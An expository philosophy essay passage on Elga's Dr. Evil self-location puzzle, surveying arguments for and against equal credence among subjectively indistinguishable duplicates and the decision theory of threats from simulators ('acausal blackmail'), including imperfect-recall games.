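Elga uses tickling to explain why your memories can't show that you are the original. You can normally trust your memory that nobody has tickled you in the last five minutes. But if you know that you forget every tickling almost at once, not remembering one is no evidence that it didn't happen. Similarly, whoever reads the message about the duplicate can trust that the childhood he remembers happened to Dr. Evil, but not that he is Dr. Evil.

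The duplicate doesn't have to exist at the same time as the original. Sebens and Carroll, in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), imagine the PDF telling Dr. Evil that it is scanning his laboratory now and will build the replica next week, and that nothing can stop it. He should then wonder whether it is already next week and he is the replica.

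Elga calls two positions similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them are in subjectively indistinguishable states. He holds that similar positions deserve equal credence, so the reader of the letter should assign a credence of one half to being Dr. Evil and one half to being Dup.

Elga rejects the much stronger claim that indistinguishable positions deserve equal credence even when they belong to different possible worlds. A brain in a vat in some other possible world could have experiences exactly like yours. The stronger claim would require you to give being that brain the same credence as being an ordinary person in a world like the one you believe in, which Elga considers absurd. You can have good reasons to think that one world is actual and the other isn't, but no such reason can favour Dr. Evil over Dup, or Dup over Dr. Evil, because they exist in the same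 world.

### The argument from a coin toss

Elga tries to prove his principle with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance. To work out what he should believe when he wakes, Elga adds a coin toss that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. The person who wakes could then be in any of four positions:

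- *a* is his credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al.
- *b* is his credence that it landed heads and he is the duplicate.
- *c* is his credence that it landed tails and he is Al.
- *d* is his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

The proof has three premises:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, since he knows the coin's chances and has learned nothing about the result. So a + b = 0.1.
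2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the toss had nothing to do with the duplication. So a/(a + c) = 0.1.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should again be 10%. So a/(a + d) = 0.1.

From the second premise, c = 9a, and from the third, d = 9a, so c and d are equal. They add up to 0.9, his credence in tails, so each is 0.45. Then a is 0.05, and since a + b = 0.1, b is also 0.05. His credence that he is Al is a + c, or one half. The toss did not affect who he is, so his credence should be the same without it.

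Elga accepts that the third premise is controversial, and defends it with another case. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. They keep the other in a coma. Whoever wakes up knows exactly what the third premise describes. Before Al fell asleep, his credence in heads was 10%. According to Elga, the person who wakes has neither gained nor lost any information about the toss, so his credence should still be 10%.

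The person who wakes remembers being Al, but that isn't a good reason for him to conclude that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. Elga says that if he did conclude this, he should announce with relief, "I made it!" Yet Al knew the night before that whoever woke would have these memories and could feel this relief, and nine times out of ten that person would be the duplicate.

Some readers may doubt that waking up in this case is equivalent to learning the fact in the third premise. For them, Elga describes a variant in which both men wake, and the toss determines which one goes into a coma five minutes later. The one who stays awake has learned exactly the fact in the premise. Shortening the delay to thirty seconds shouldn't change what he ought to believe, and neither should removing it, which turns the variant back into the coma case.

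### Is the argument circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Elga assumes what he set out to prove. They say the person who wakes has lost information, because Al knew who he was the night before, but has also gained information, because he now knows that who he is depends on how the coin landed.

Let p be the credence he would give to being Al if both men had woken. When he learns that only one has, Bayes' rule makes his credence in heads

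0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)).

If p is 0.5, this is 10%, as Elga says. It rises to 50% if p is 0.9 and to about 92% if p is 0.99. The third premise is therefore true only if p is 0.5, which is what Elga wants to conclude. Anyone who starts with another value of p and repeats Elga's derivation with the matching credence in heads gets the same p back.

Azhar and colleagues still find the principle reasonable when nothing favours either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans. They deny only that anyone has proved the principle. Elga replied by email that the third premise needed no defence if it appealed to people who hadn't already accepted the principle. They agreed that this would remove the circularity, but they didn't find the premise appealing.

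The premise has some support that doesn't assume p is one half. If the researchers ran the coma case with 1,000 people, about 900 of those who woke would be duplicates. If everyone who woke gave heads a credence of 50%, as they would if p were 0.9, they would expect 500 heads, but there would be only about 100. This supports a credence of 10%. The formula of Azhar and colleagues can then be used in reverse to derive p from that credence, which gives one half.

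Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, accepts that 10% may be the right answer when only one person wakes, but denies that it applies when both do. In the coma case, the two remaining possibilities belong to different possible worlds, one where the coin landed heads and one where it landed tails, and a physical process, the toss, determined which is actual. When both men wake up, Al and the duplicate exist in the same world, and no process assigned the person wondering who he is to one body rather than the other. Adlam concludes that this person can divide his credence between being Al and being the duplicate however he likes, as long as the numbers obey the laws of probability.

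In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) argue that physics has a related gap, because physical theories don't always determine what an agent should expect to observe. They also argue that ordinary duplication raises difficulties usually attributed to quantum mechanics.

If the facts don't determine these credences, Adlam thinks they express how much someone cares about each of the people he might be. She describes five copies who spend a year in comas, fed in proportion to the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. When they wake, and before they can notice their own weight, each has to bet on which number was theirs. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will be right. If they care more about heavier people, they should all bet on 10. She thinks neither bet is irrational. She also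 thinks people who argue that we are probably in a simulation should say only that we ought to believe this if we care equally about all our copies.

This helps Dr. Evil less than it seems to. He is selfish and cares about whether he himself will be tortured, so he can't decide how much to care about each man without knowing which one he is. Adlam acknowledges that copies in this position can't devise a strategy that favours "me" over the others.

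### Other reasons for equal credence

The principle may not need Elga's proof. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes (2024) imagines two indistinguishable rooms, each containing one of two duplicates. An occupant could consistently give a credence of 0.281 to being in the first room, but Builes thinks one half is the only answer that isn't arbitrary.

He also points out that unequal credences lead to a strange disagreement. Suppose one reader of the PDF's letter is 90% confident that he is Dr. Evil. The other reader has the same evidence and reasons the same way, so he is also 90% confident that he is Dr. Evil. Each believes the other will probably be the one to suffer. If both instead give one half to each possibility, they agree about the danger each is in. Adlam replies that the disagreement is only a problem if there is one rational way to divide the credence, which is the point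 in dispute.

Sebens and Carroll reach equal credence from a different principle. They hold that your credence in being one of several people with identical experiences shouldn't depend on what their surroundings are like. Dr. Evil's laboratory and its replica differ only in their surroundings, since one is on the moon and the other on Earth. If the surroundings are irrelevant, nothing favours either laboratory. Sebens and Carroll admit that such a quick proof may make people doubt the principle behind it. Adlam objects that a symmetry between two laboratories can't determine anyone's credences unless it belongs to a process that put the person in one of them.

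### What if the two readers have different evidence?

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson raises several objections to Elga's principle. One is that, on some views, the evidence an experience gives you depends on what it lets you know. Dr. Evil might know that he is on the moon because he is there and his senses are working properly, while Dup doesn't know this because he isn't there. Dr. Evil's evidence would then rule out being Dup, even though their experiences feel exactly alike.

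On a related view of experience, two prisoners looking at identical coffee cups in identical cells have different experiences, because each sees a different cup. Two people in different places would then rarely, if ever, be in similar positions in Elga's sense, so the principle could still be true but would hardly ever apply.

Weatherson doesn't consider this a devastating objection, because Elga surely rejects both views. Builes avoids the objection by restating the principle so that it covers only positions compatible with a person's evidence, whatever counts as evidence. Someone who thinks that Dr. Evil's evidence rules out being Dup can accept this version and still hold that Dr. Evil may ignore the letter. But Dup would reason the same way, believe that he had the same evidence, and refuse to surrender. This reasoning is safe only for Dr. Evil, who was never in danger, and neither man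 can check which one he is.

Weatherson also found a loophole in Elga's principle. In his example, Leslie knows that she will wake twice in the night and forget the first time, as O'Leary did in the trunk of his car. She has also discovered an element whose half-life is between one and two nanoseconds. Each of Elga's positions includes an exact half-life, and Leslie gives none of the infinitely many possible values a credence above zero. All her exact positions therefore have the same credence, zero, so she satisfies the principle even if she is certain, for no reason, that this is her second waking. Dr. Evil could escape the PDF's threat in the same way by hearing about a new element.

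Weatherson suggests closing the loophole with a version of Elga's principle that applies to broader descriptions, such as "I am on my first waking" and "I am on my second". Two such descriptions should get equal credence if every world that contains one person fitting either description also contains exactly one fitting the other, and their experiences always match. Weatherson thinks anyone who accepts the original principle should accept this version too.

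### A thousand coloured cells

In another of Weatherson's cases, this one about near-copies, Dr. Evil has made 999 duplicates of a student called Dakota and put all thousand Dakotas in numbered cells. The walls of cell 0 are green, and the colour changes gradually from cell to cell through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Nobody can distinguish the colours of neighbouring cells.

If a Dakota in a green cell can't tell cell 0 from cell 1, Elga's principle requires her to give equal credence to being in either. The same goes for cells 1 and 2, cells 2 and 3, and so on around the circle. She would then have to think she is as likely to be in cell 500, which is bright red, as in cell 0, although she can see that her walls are green.

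Weatherson thinks Elga has two good replies. Elga could follow the philosopher Delia Graff Fara in doubting that different colours are ever truly indistinguishable. Or he could count two positions as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same other positions. Cells 0 and 1 then wouldn't be similar, because a cell a little further along may be just distinguishable from one of them and not from the other. Either reply would confine the principle to very exact duplicates, so it might not apply to copies made by a slightly careless simulator.

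### Infinitely many duplicates

Dr. Evil then makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan. He writes 0 on the original's left leg, 1 on the first duplicate's and so on, in ink that none of them can see. If Morgan gives every number the same credence of being hers, that credence has to be zero, since infinitely many equal credences above zero would add up to more than 1. Her credences then add up to zero, but they should add up to 1, because she is certain that she has some number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of a numbered list of exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities.

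The trouble gets worse if Dr. Evil has also made Morgan immortal. Every fifty years he wipes her memory and writes the number of wipes so far on her right leg. Equal credence then gives conflicting probabilities that her left number is at least as large as her right. If the left number is 57, only 58 right numbers would make this true and infinitely many would make it false, so its probability is zero. The same goes for any other left number. But if the right number is 68, only 68 left numbers would make it false, so its probability is 1. Morgan therefore knows that seeing her left leg would make her certain that the left number is smaller, while seeing her right leg would make her certain that it isn't.

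Builes would either give up countable additivity, which some mathematicians already doubted, or restrict the principle to worlds with finitely many duplicates. The restriction handles Morgan's case, but it doesn't obviously solve another case from Weatherson. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he releases Odysseus, makes two duplicates of him as he was before the roll, and rolls once more for both. If this roll isn't a 6 either, he makes two duplicates of each, and he carries on until he tortures somebody.

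Odysseus waits for one roll, so his chance of torture seems to be 1 in 6. But if the process stops after the first roll, there is only one Odysseus, and Dr. Evil tortures him. If it stops after the second roll, Dr. Evil tortures two out of three, and after the third, four out of seven. The fraction is always more than half, so if Odysseus gives equal credence to being each of the people in a given world, he seems more likely than not to be tortured. The process will almost certainly stop, so every outcome with a chance above zero involves finitely many people.

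These puzzles don't help Dr. Evil, who has only one duplicate. They matter more to anyone who fears distant simulators on the grounds that reality might be infinite, because an infinite reality might contain infinitely many copies of that person.

### Can ignorance justify a precise number?

Weatherson's main objection is that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. Someone watching a roulette wheel doesn't know where the ball will land, but has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Nobody has a similar reason to assign a particular probability to a given price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks the question of whether one is Dr. Evil or Dup is like the question about copper, because knowing nothing that favours either answer isn't the same as knowing that they are equally likely.

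He suggests using a range of credences instead of a single number. The reader might have a credence between 0.4 and 0.6 in being Dr. Evil, and the same range for being Dup. The range could even run from 0 to 1. This treats both possibilities alike without assigning each a probability of exactly one half.

It also gives Weatherson a reply to the coma case. Suppose Jane knows that her neighbour Mack rolled a die to choose which of six horses to bet on. At first, her credence that he rolled a 2 is exactly one in six. Then she hears a party next door and realises that Mack won his bet, so he rolled a 2 only if horse 2 won the race. Jane knows nothing about horses and has no idea how likely that was, so her credence about the die becomes vague. Similarly, the person who wakes in the coma case learns that the coin landed heads only if he is Al. His credence in heads may become vague, although he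 has no reason to raise or lower it. For all he knows, even the thoughts that come to him on waking might be evidence about who he is.

Builes asks what could justify one range over another, such as 0.4 to 0.6 rather than 0.3 to 0.7. The range from 0 to 1 avoids this question, but on the usual interpretation it means that someone in one of the two rooms is no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is in the first room. That seems wrong, though supporters of imprecise credences may be willing to accept it. Weatherson's view still requires Dr. Evil to doubt who he is, but it doesn't specify how much.

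### A bias against being deceived

In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider a different way to avoid equal credence, starting from the worry that it leads to scepticism. Some cosmological theories predict huge numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, have a random experience and disappear a moment later. Suppose the scientific evidence supported a theory on which most beings with your evidence were Boltzmann brains. If you had to give equal credence to being each of these beings, you couldn't believe both that the theory was true and that you were an ordinary person, so you would have to distrust either the science or your senses.

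Dogramaci and colleagues explore a bias towards positions in which one isn't massively deceived, expressed as a discount factor. If the factor is 0.1, being deceived starts with a tenth of the probability of being undeceived in the same world. Dup is badly deceived about his location and his past, so the reader's credence in being Dup would fall from one half to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. But the discount keeps this credence low only if there are few duplicates. If the PDF made 1,000, the odds that the reader was one of them would be 100 to 1.

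The bias also has odd results. Suppose an undeceived person lives in a green room on Monday and then dies. A fair coin is tossed that night to decide whether Tuesday's person will be another undeceived person in a green room (tails) or someone deceived by green light in a white room (heads). Someone who knows it is Monday should give heads a credence of one half, because the toss is still to come. With a discount of 0.1, Tuesday after heads has a relative weight of 0.1, and the other three positions (Monday before heads, Monday before tails and Tuesday after tails) have a weight of 1 each. Someone who doesn't know which day it is should therefore start with a credence of 1.1/3.1, or about 35%, that the fair coin lands heads.

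In 2025, Dogramaci and Schoenfield argued that equal credence had absurd consequences. Dogramaci and colleagues, including Schoenfield, are now more cautious. They accept that two of the earlier arguments rest on questionable assumptions, and that the third reveals only the sceptical problems people already expected. They note that Elga's principle is weaker than their main target, which gives equal starting probability to all positions in a world, including those of people with different experiences.

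### The race to build duplicates

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion. If he is right, Dr. Evil could have prepared for the PDF's letter by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same subjective state as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. With 300 brains, the letter would have 302 readers, including Dr. Evil and Dup. Each reader should be 99% confident that he is one of the brains, so he shouldn't surrender.

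The PDF could respond by making 5,000 more duplicates and torturing any that refused to surrender. The reader should then be about 94% confident that he belongs to the PDF. If Dr. Evil had built another two million brains, the reader should again think he more likely belongs to Dr. Evil. Elga doesn't like the idea that the fate of the Earth could depend on this "brain race".

An anonymous referee suggested that Dr. Evil could remember that he built the brains and conclude that he isn't one of them. Elga replies, as before, that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil built the brains, but every brain has the same memory, so he can't use it to rule out being one.

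A bias against deception wouldn't stop the race. With a discount factor of one in a thousand, the PDF would need about 1,000 duplicates to create as much doubt as one does under equal credence. Once both the PDF and Dr. Evil had millions, the discount would make almost no difference, because it applies equally to both sides' duplicates.

The PDF and Dr. Evil can compete by making more brains because the reader of the message knows how many each side has made. A distant simulator can't tell its target how many duplicates it is running, so running another billion wouldn't change the target's credences.

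### If nobody knows whether there is a duplicate

Dr. Evil can be sure that Dup exists because the PDF never lies. Suppose instead that he thinks the letter has only a 1% chance of being true. If he keeps that figure and divides it equally between being Dr. Evil and being Dup, his credence in being Dup is 0.5%. The equal division follows from Elga's principle, but the 1% has to come from what he knows about the PDF.

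The same is true of Weatherson's broader version, which applies only if every world containing an original also contains a duplicate. If there might be no duplicate, the principle determines how to divide credence within the worlds that contain duplicates, but not how likely those worlds are.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) makes this point with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake Beauty only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first waking. Elga's principle makes the two tails wakings equally likely, but it doesn't apply to the heads waking, which belongs to a different possible world. Elga gives each of the three wakings a credence of one third, but he needs another premise to justify this. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, someone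 who knows it is Monday should give heads a credence of one half, which makes the heads waking and the first tails waking equally likely.

Whether a distant simulator exists isn't a coin toss that the target knows is still to come, so this extra premise doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the target begins with one chance in a million that a simulator exists and runs a million duplicates of it, and is otherwise sure that it has none. There are at least three ways it could divide its credence:

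| Rule | Credence in being a duplicate |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the chance of the simulator at one in a million, and divide it equally within that world | about 1 in a million |
| Multiply the credence in each world by the number of indistinguishable positions in it, then rescale | 1 in 2 |
| Give every indistinguishable position in either world equal credence | 99.9998% |

All three satisfy Elga's principle, because each treats all the positions in the simulator's world alike. The third follows the claim about different worlds that Elga calls absurd. The second resembles his answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, but Dogramaci and colleagues point out he never gave a general theory that implies it. Adlam thinks that learning only where you are within a world shouldn't change your view of which world is actual, and this favours the first.

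A target can therefore accept everything Elga says about Dr. Evil and still be almost certain that nobody has duplicated it. Elga uses a story by the philosopher Hartry Field to show what kind of evidence could change the target's mind. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled MAINTENANCE MAN DUSTS BRAINS IN VATS. If he is confident that some of the brains are in the same state as he is, he should wonder whether he is one of them, and if there are very many, he should be confident that he is. He has seen the vats and read the label, whereas someone who has only imagined a distant simulator has no comparable reason to think that duplicates exist.

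Dogramaci and colleagues note that someone could obey Elga's principle and still escape most sceptical arguments by starting with an "insanely high" probability that nobody duplicates their experience. But that person would have to remain confident even as the evidence for duplicates grew. If engineers came close to building machines that could give brains in vats experiences like ours, they would have to expect the project to fail.

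It is also unclear whether Elga's principle covers simulators in other universes. An original on Earth and duplicates in a separate universe deserve equal credence if a possible world is the whole of reality, but if it is a single connected universe, they belong to different worlds and the principle doesn't apply to them. Builes argues that how to apply the principle depends on one's views about what reality contains. Adlam counts a whole multiverse as one possible world because its universes could usually affect one another or have causes in common. A simulator in a universe with no such connection to ours might therefore fall outside the principle, but one in a galaxy too distant ever to send us a signal would not.

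## What should an agent do if it may be the duplicate?

Suppose the target has assigned some credence to being a duplicate, whether by Elga's principle or another method. What it should do then depends on what it could lose. The original loses c, the cost of building the machine, if it obeys, and a duplicate loses h, the threatened harm, if it refuses. Neither loses anything otherwise, since nobody can punish the original and the simulator spares any duplicate that obeys.

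| | If the target is the original | If the target is a duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It obeys | loses c | loses nothing |
| It refuses | loses nothing | loses h |

A selfish target cares only about what happens to itself, whichever of these beings it is. Let p be its credence that it is a duplicate. It expects to lose (1 − p)c by obeying and ph by refusing, so it should obey if

p·h > (1 − p)·c.

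If the target knows it has exactly one duplicate, as Dr. Evil does, p is one half and the condition becomes h > c.

Suppose the target gives only 1% credence to a simulator that runs 1,000 duplicates. If it keeps that figure at 1% and divides it equally among the original and the 1,000 duplicates, p is just under 1%, and it should obey only if h is greater than about 99c. If building the machine would cause it a day of misery, it should build under a threat of 100 days of misery but not under a threat of 90.

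The threshold is very different if the target instead multiplies its credence in each world by the number of indistinguishable positions there, which is another of the rules compatible with Elga's principle:

| What the target believes | Threshold for h if it keeps the simulator's chance fixed | Threshold for h if it multiplies by the number of positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is certainly one duplicate | c | c |
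| 1% chance of one duplicate | 199c | 100c |
| 1% chance of 1,000 duplicates | about 99c | c/10 |
| One-in-a-million chance of a million duplicates | about 1,000,000c | c |

Under the first rule, the threshold for a 1% chance is at least 99c, however many duplicates there are. Under the second, each extra duplicate lowers the threshold, so a target that imagines enough duplicates should give in to a threat of very mild harm.

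These figures assume that a duplicate loses nothing by obeying. If the duplicate also has to do the work before the simulator lets it go, the agent loses c by obeying whether it is the original or the duplicate, and the condition becomes p·h > c. The threshold for h is then 2c for one known duplicate and about 100c for a 1% chance of 1,000 duplicates. A simulator could avoid this increase by stopping the simulation as soon as the duplicate has chosen.

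### Why the threat works on a causal decision theorist

Despite its name, acausal blackmail can also be a concern for agents with conventional ideas about rational choice. A selfish target that follows causal decision theory uses exactly the calculation above. If it is the original, refusing lets it avoid losing c. If it is a duplicate, refusing causes the simulator to hurt it. The simulator is causally isolated only from the original, so it can still punish a duplicate for refusing.

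An evidential decision theorist would also consider whether obeying is evidence that the target is the original or a duplicate. Exact duplicates choose as the original does, so the target's choice is not evidence either way. Its credence stays at p, and the same inequality applies.

Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree if the duplicates don't behave like the original. Suppose there is one duplicate, and the simulator has copied the target so badly that the duplicate obeys 90% of the time while the original obeys 50% of the time. Refusing is evidence of being the original. A target that refuses should be about 17% confident (0.1/0.6) that it is the duplicate, and one that obeys should be about 36% confident (0.5/1.4) that it is the original. An evidential decision theorist therefore obeys only if h is greater than about 2.1c. A causal decision theorist ignores this evidence and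 still obeys if h is greater than c.

Some causal decision theorists have tried to use the same doubt about who they are to win more money in Newcomb's problem, where the participant might be the predictor's simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a participant who gives each possibility a credence of one half, with $1,000 in the second box. Taking one box gains $1 million if the participant is the simulation and loses $1,000 if the participant is real, for an average gain of $499,500.

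The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that this calculation assumes the simulated participant cares about the real one's winnings. If both are selfish, and the predictor will end the simulation as soon as the simulated participant has chosen, that participant has no use for the money. The real one gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so a selfish causal decision theorist who doesn't know which one he is still takes both.

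This objection doesn't help the blackmailer's target. The simulator threatens the duplicate itself, so the duplicate has a selfish reason to obey. A target that might be the duplicate has that reason too.

### If the target is sure it is the original

In a variant of the standard scenario, the target feels sure that it is the original but cares about the hostages. This is a little odd, because exact duplicates would feel just as sure and be wrong, so the original's confidence needs some justification that the duplicates lack. The target might hold one of the views of evidence that Weatherson described, on which Dr. Evil can know he is on the moon. More plausibly, the hostages are near-copies that look different from the target, for example because they wear red hats and it wears a blue one.

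Suppose the target gives a hostage's welfare a weight of w, where w = 1 would mean caring about the hostage as much as about itself. If the target is a causal decision theorist, increasing w makes no difference to its decision, because nothing the original does affects the hostages. Obeying would only leave the target worse off by c.

An evidential decision theorist takes into account that the hostages will do whatever the original does. If it refuses, all N of them refuse and suffer. If it obeys, they all obey and the simulator spares them. A logical decision theorist reaches the same verdict. On both theories, the target should obey if

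N·w·h > c.

Suppose a target has 1,000 perfectly matched duplicates and cares about each of them a thousandth as much as about itself. It would lose one unit by obeying, and each duplicate that refused would lose 20. The weighted loss from refusing, N·w·h, is then 1,000 × 0.001 × 20 = 20, which is more than one, so the target should obey. With only ten duplicates, the weighted loss would be 0.2, and the target should refuse. It should also refuse if there were 1,000 duplicates but it gave the simulator only a 1% chance of existing, because the expected loss would be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2.

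If a target is sure that it is the original and doesn't care about the duplicates held hostage (w = 0), no theory gives it a reason to obey the simulator.

### Does one twin control the other?

The case for obeying on the hostages' behalf depends on the original's choice matching theirs. The twins in the hotel matched only nine times in ten. Carlsmith makes the match perfect by imagining a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. Somebody copies it and runs the two copies far apart on identical inputs. Each can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself, and both choose before light could travel between them.

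Causal decision theory tells each copy to take the $1,000, since its choice doesn't affect what the other copy sends. Suppose a copy starts out 99% confident that the other won't send anything. By the causal calculation, sending is worth 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, and taking is worth $11,000. Carlsmith objects that the copy shouldn't expect either amount. The copies can't make different choices, so it will get $1 million if it sends the money and only $1,000 if it doesn't. He therefore thinks it would be crazy not to send the money.

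Carlsmith concludes that each copy has a kind of control over the other. If one copy wants some words to appear on the other's whiteboard, it only has to write them on its own. Even if it were offered $10 million to make the two boards differ, it would always fail. He finds this very strange, but thinks a good theory of choice has to take it into account.

One reader objected that if the program is deterministic and both copies are going to take the $1,000, then sending the money was never possible either. Another compared the copies to two atoms with the same starting position and velocity, which move alike without either controlling the other. Carlsmith answers that every choice in a deterministic world is fixed in advance. The past may already have fixed whether you will make a sandwich, but you still decide by making one or not. If that gives you control over your lunch, he sees no reason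 why you couldn't have the same sort of control over things you can't causally affect, such as your copy's choice. His argument depends on compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if the past determines what they will do.

Soares agrees that the copies should send the money, but he describes the situation differently in his published comments on Carlsmith's argument. He thinks acting in two places seems like magic only because Carlsmith uses "you" for a single body. In his view, there is no fact about which of two exact copies is you until they see something different. Until then you are in both places, so it isn't surprising that you act in both.

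For people who are less alike, Soares uses the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a deer if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Two players on opposite sides of a room may both do the same simple calculation and go for the deer. Soares says this shared calculation controls both players, and neither player controls the other. When Carlsmith asked whether he controls the output of his own algorithm, Soares replied that the algorithm controls Carlsmith's output.

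Carlsmith found this way of talking coherent and expected any remaining disagreement to be about words. That seems right for the decision about the hostages. Whether we say that the original controls its duplicates or that an algorithm controls all of them, they will all obey or all refuse, and N·w·h > c gives the same answer. Soares's description is more useful when the duplicates aren't exact, because it focuses on how much of the reasoning they share.

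### Hostages that are only similar

A distant simulator that has to guess at its target will probably make mistakes. Carlsmith thinks his argument survives small copying errors, hats of different colours, and some randomness in the surroundings. As long as the two choices remain correlated, each copy should take the correlation into account. He admits that the correlation may be fragile. If one copy sees a light that means the other has already chosen, it may decide that its own choice no longer matters and keep the money, even though the other copy, which saw no light, may have sent the million.

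Let d be a hostage's chance of obeying if the original obeys, minus its chance of obeying if the original refuses. For exact duplicates, d is 1. The target should obey if N·w·h·d > c, so a simulator with more hostages can use less accurate copies. In the example with 1,000 hostages, N·w·h was 20 and c was 1, so the target should obey if d is more than 5%. If the hostages obey 53% of the time when the original obeys and 47% of the time when it refuses, d is 6%, which is enough.

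But how large is d likely to be? Soares points out that two people who would both hunt the deer might have no chance of making the same drawing. If he and Carlsmith each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, he wouldn't expect them to get the bonus. In the stag hunt, both do the same simple calculation, whereas a drawing depends on much more of a person's character and memories.

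Deciding whether to obey could resemble either task. If the target compares N·w·h with c and acts on the result, a rough copy that uses the same rule and the same numbers will do the same. But someone who worries over half-remembered arguments about simulators is doing something more like drawing. Soares says that people who waver over Newcomb's problem bring far more of themselves into the decision than he does. A rough copy of such a person might easily decide differently. The correlation would then be weakest for the people most likely to worry about the hostages.

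Evidential and logical decision theorists may also disagree about what counts towards d. Suppose the simulator has given its hostages the original's nervous temperament, but they reason differently from the original. Obeying would be evidence that the original is nervous, and so that the hostages are nervous too and will probably obey. An evidential decision theorist counts this correlation, but a logical decision theorist ignores it, as she ignored the evidence that a long shower gave about Ann's cold.

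### Games for forgetful players

Game theorists have studied similar decisions by imagining one forgetful player instead of several copies. A player has imperfect recall if she forgets something she knew earlier in the game. She is absentminded if she can't tell whether she has faced her current decision before. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that an AI that acts both in the real world and in simulations has the same problem. The same program makes a decision at several points without knowing which point it has reached.

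An example in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, has payoffs that fit a story about a driver. She will pass up to three identical junctions, and can never remember how many she has already passed. She gets 10 if she turns off at the third junction, 1 if she never turns off, and nothing if she turns off at the first or second. If she plans always to turn off, she gets nothing. If she plans never to turn off, she gets 1. She does better by leaving it to chance. If she drives on with probability x at each junction, her expected payoff is

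10x²(1 − x) + x³,

which is highest when x is 20/27, or about 74%. She then expects 1.83.

Suppose she sets out with the bad plan of always turning off, then reconsiders at a junction. A causal decision theorist considers changing only the choice she is making now. If she drives on here, she will still turn off at the next junction and get nothing, so she has no reason to change. An evidential decision theorist assumes that she will decide the same way at the other junctions as she does here. Driving on with 74% probability at each junction would be worth 1.83, so she drops the plan.

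A plan is an equilibrium for a decision theory if someone following it never has a reason, by that theory, to depart from it. Always turning off is an equilibrium for the causal theory but not for the evidential one. The best plan, with its 74%, is an equilibrium for both, provided the driver forms her beliefs about where she is in a suitable way.

An agent that may be the duplicate can form beliefs about its situation using one of two leading rules, thirding or double halving. Under thirding, named after the answer of one third in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the agent gives each point in the game a credence proportional to how often it should expect to be there. Under double halving, the agent considers each possible course of the game as a whole, rules out those that never include its present situation, and rescales the original probabilities of the rest. If the target of a threat may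 be in a simulation, thirding multiplies its credence in each world by the number of positions there, while double halving leaves the probability of a simulator unchanged.

Building on 1997 work by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed how these rules fit with the decision theories. As Tewolde and colleagues restate their results, the policy that is best in advance is always an equilibrium for an evidential decision theorist who uses double halving. Every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium for a causal decision theorist who uses thirding. The driver who always turns off is a counterexample to the reverse.

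The hostage case makes a good test. Suppose again that there is a 1% chance of a simulator with 1,000 duplicates, and that the original and the duplicates all want to keep their total losses as low as possible. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.01 × 1,000 × h, or 10h. A policy of obeying costs c whether or not the simulator exists, so the best policy in advance is to obey if h is greater than c/10. Combining each decision theory with each rule for beliefs gives these thresholds:

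| Decision theory | Rule for beliefs | Threshold for h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | double halving | c/10 |
| Causal | thirding | c/10 |
| Causal | double halving | about 99c |
| Evidential | thirding | about c/910 |

The first two combinations agree with the best advance policy because each counts the thousand duplicates once. The evidential decision theorist counts them among the consequences of her choice, since they will all do as she does. The causal decision theorist thinks her choice affects only herself, but counts the duplicates when she works out how likely she is to be one of them. An agent who combines evidential decision theory with thirding counts them both ways and gives in too easily. An agent who combines causal decision theory with double halving barely counts them at all, and holds out against threats when the best advance policy is to give in.

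*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves a related result for games whose payoffs add up across decisions. In these games, a causal decision theorist who uses thirding always maximises her expected payoff, as calculated in advance. One who answers one half in the Sleeping Beauty problem may not, because she gives too little weight to outcomes in which she wakes many times. The 99c figure for the 1% case comes from the same way of assigning probabilities.

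The blackmail game is additive as long as the simulator punishes each duplicate for its own refusal. If the simulator threatened to harm all 1,000 duplicates unless every one obeyed, the target would be in a trap like the driver's. A duplicate that expected the others to refuse would gain nothing by obeying, because it would be harmed anyway. Refusal by every duplicate would then be an equilibrium under causal decision theory, however terrible the harm. An evidential decision theorist would still expect that if she obeyed, the others would too, and the simulator would spare them all. A simulator that wanted to influence causal decision theorists would therefore do better to punish each duplicate only for its own refusal.

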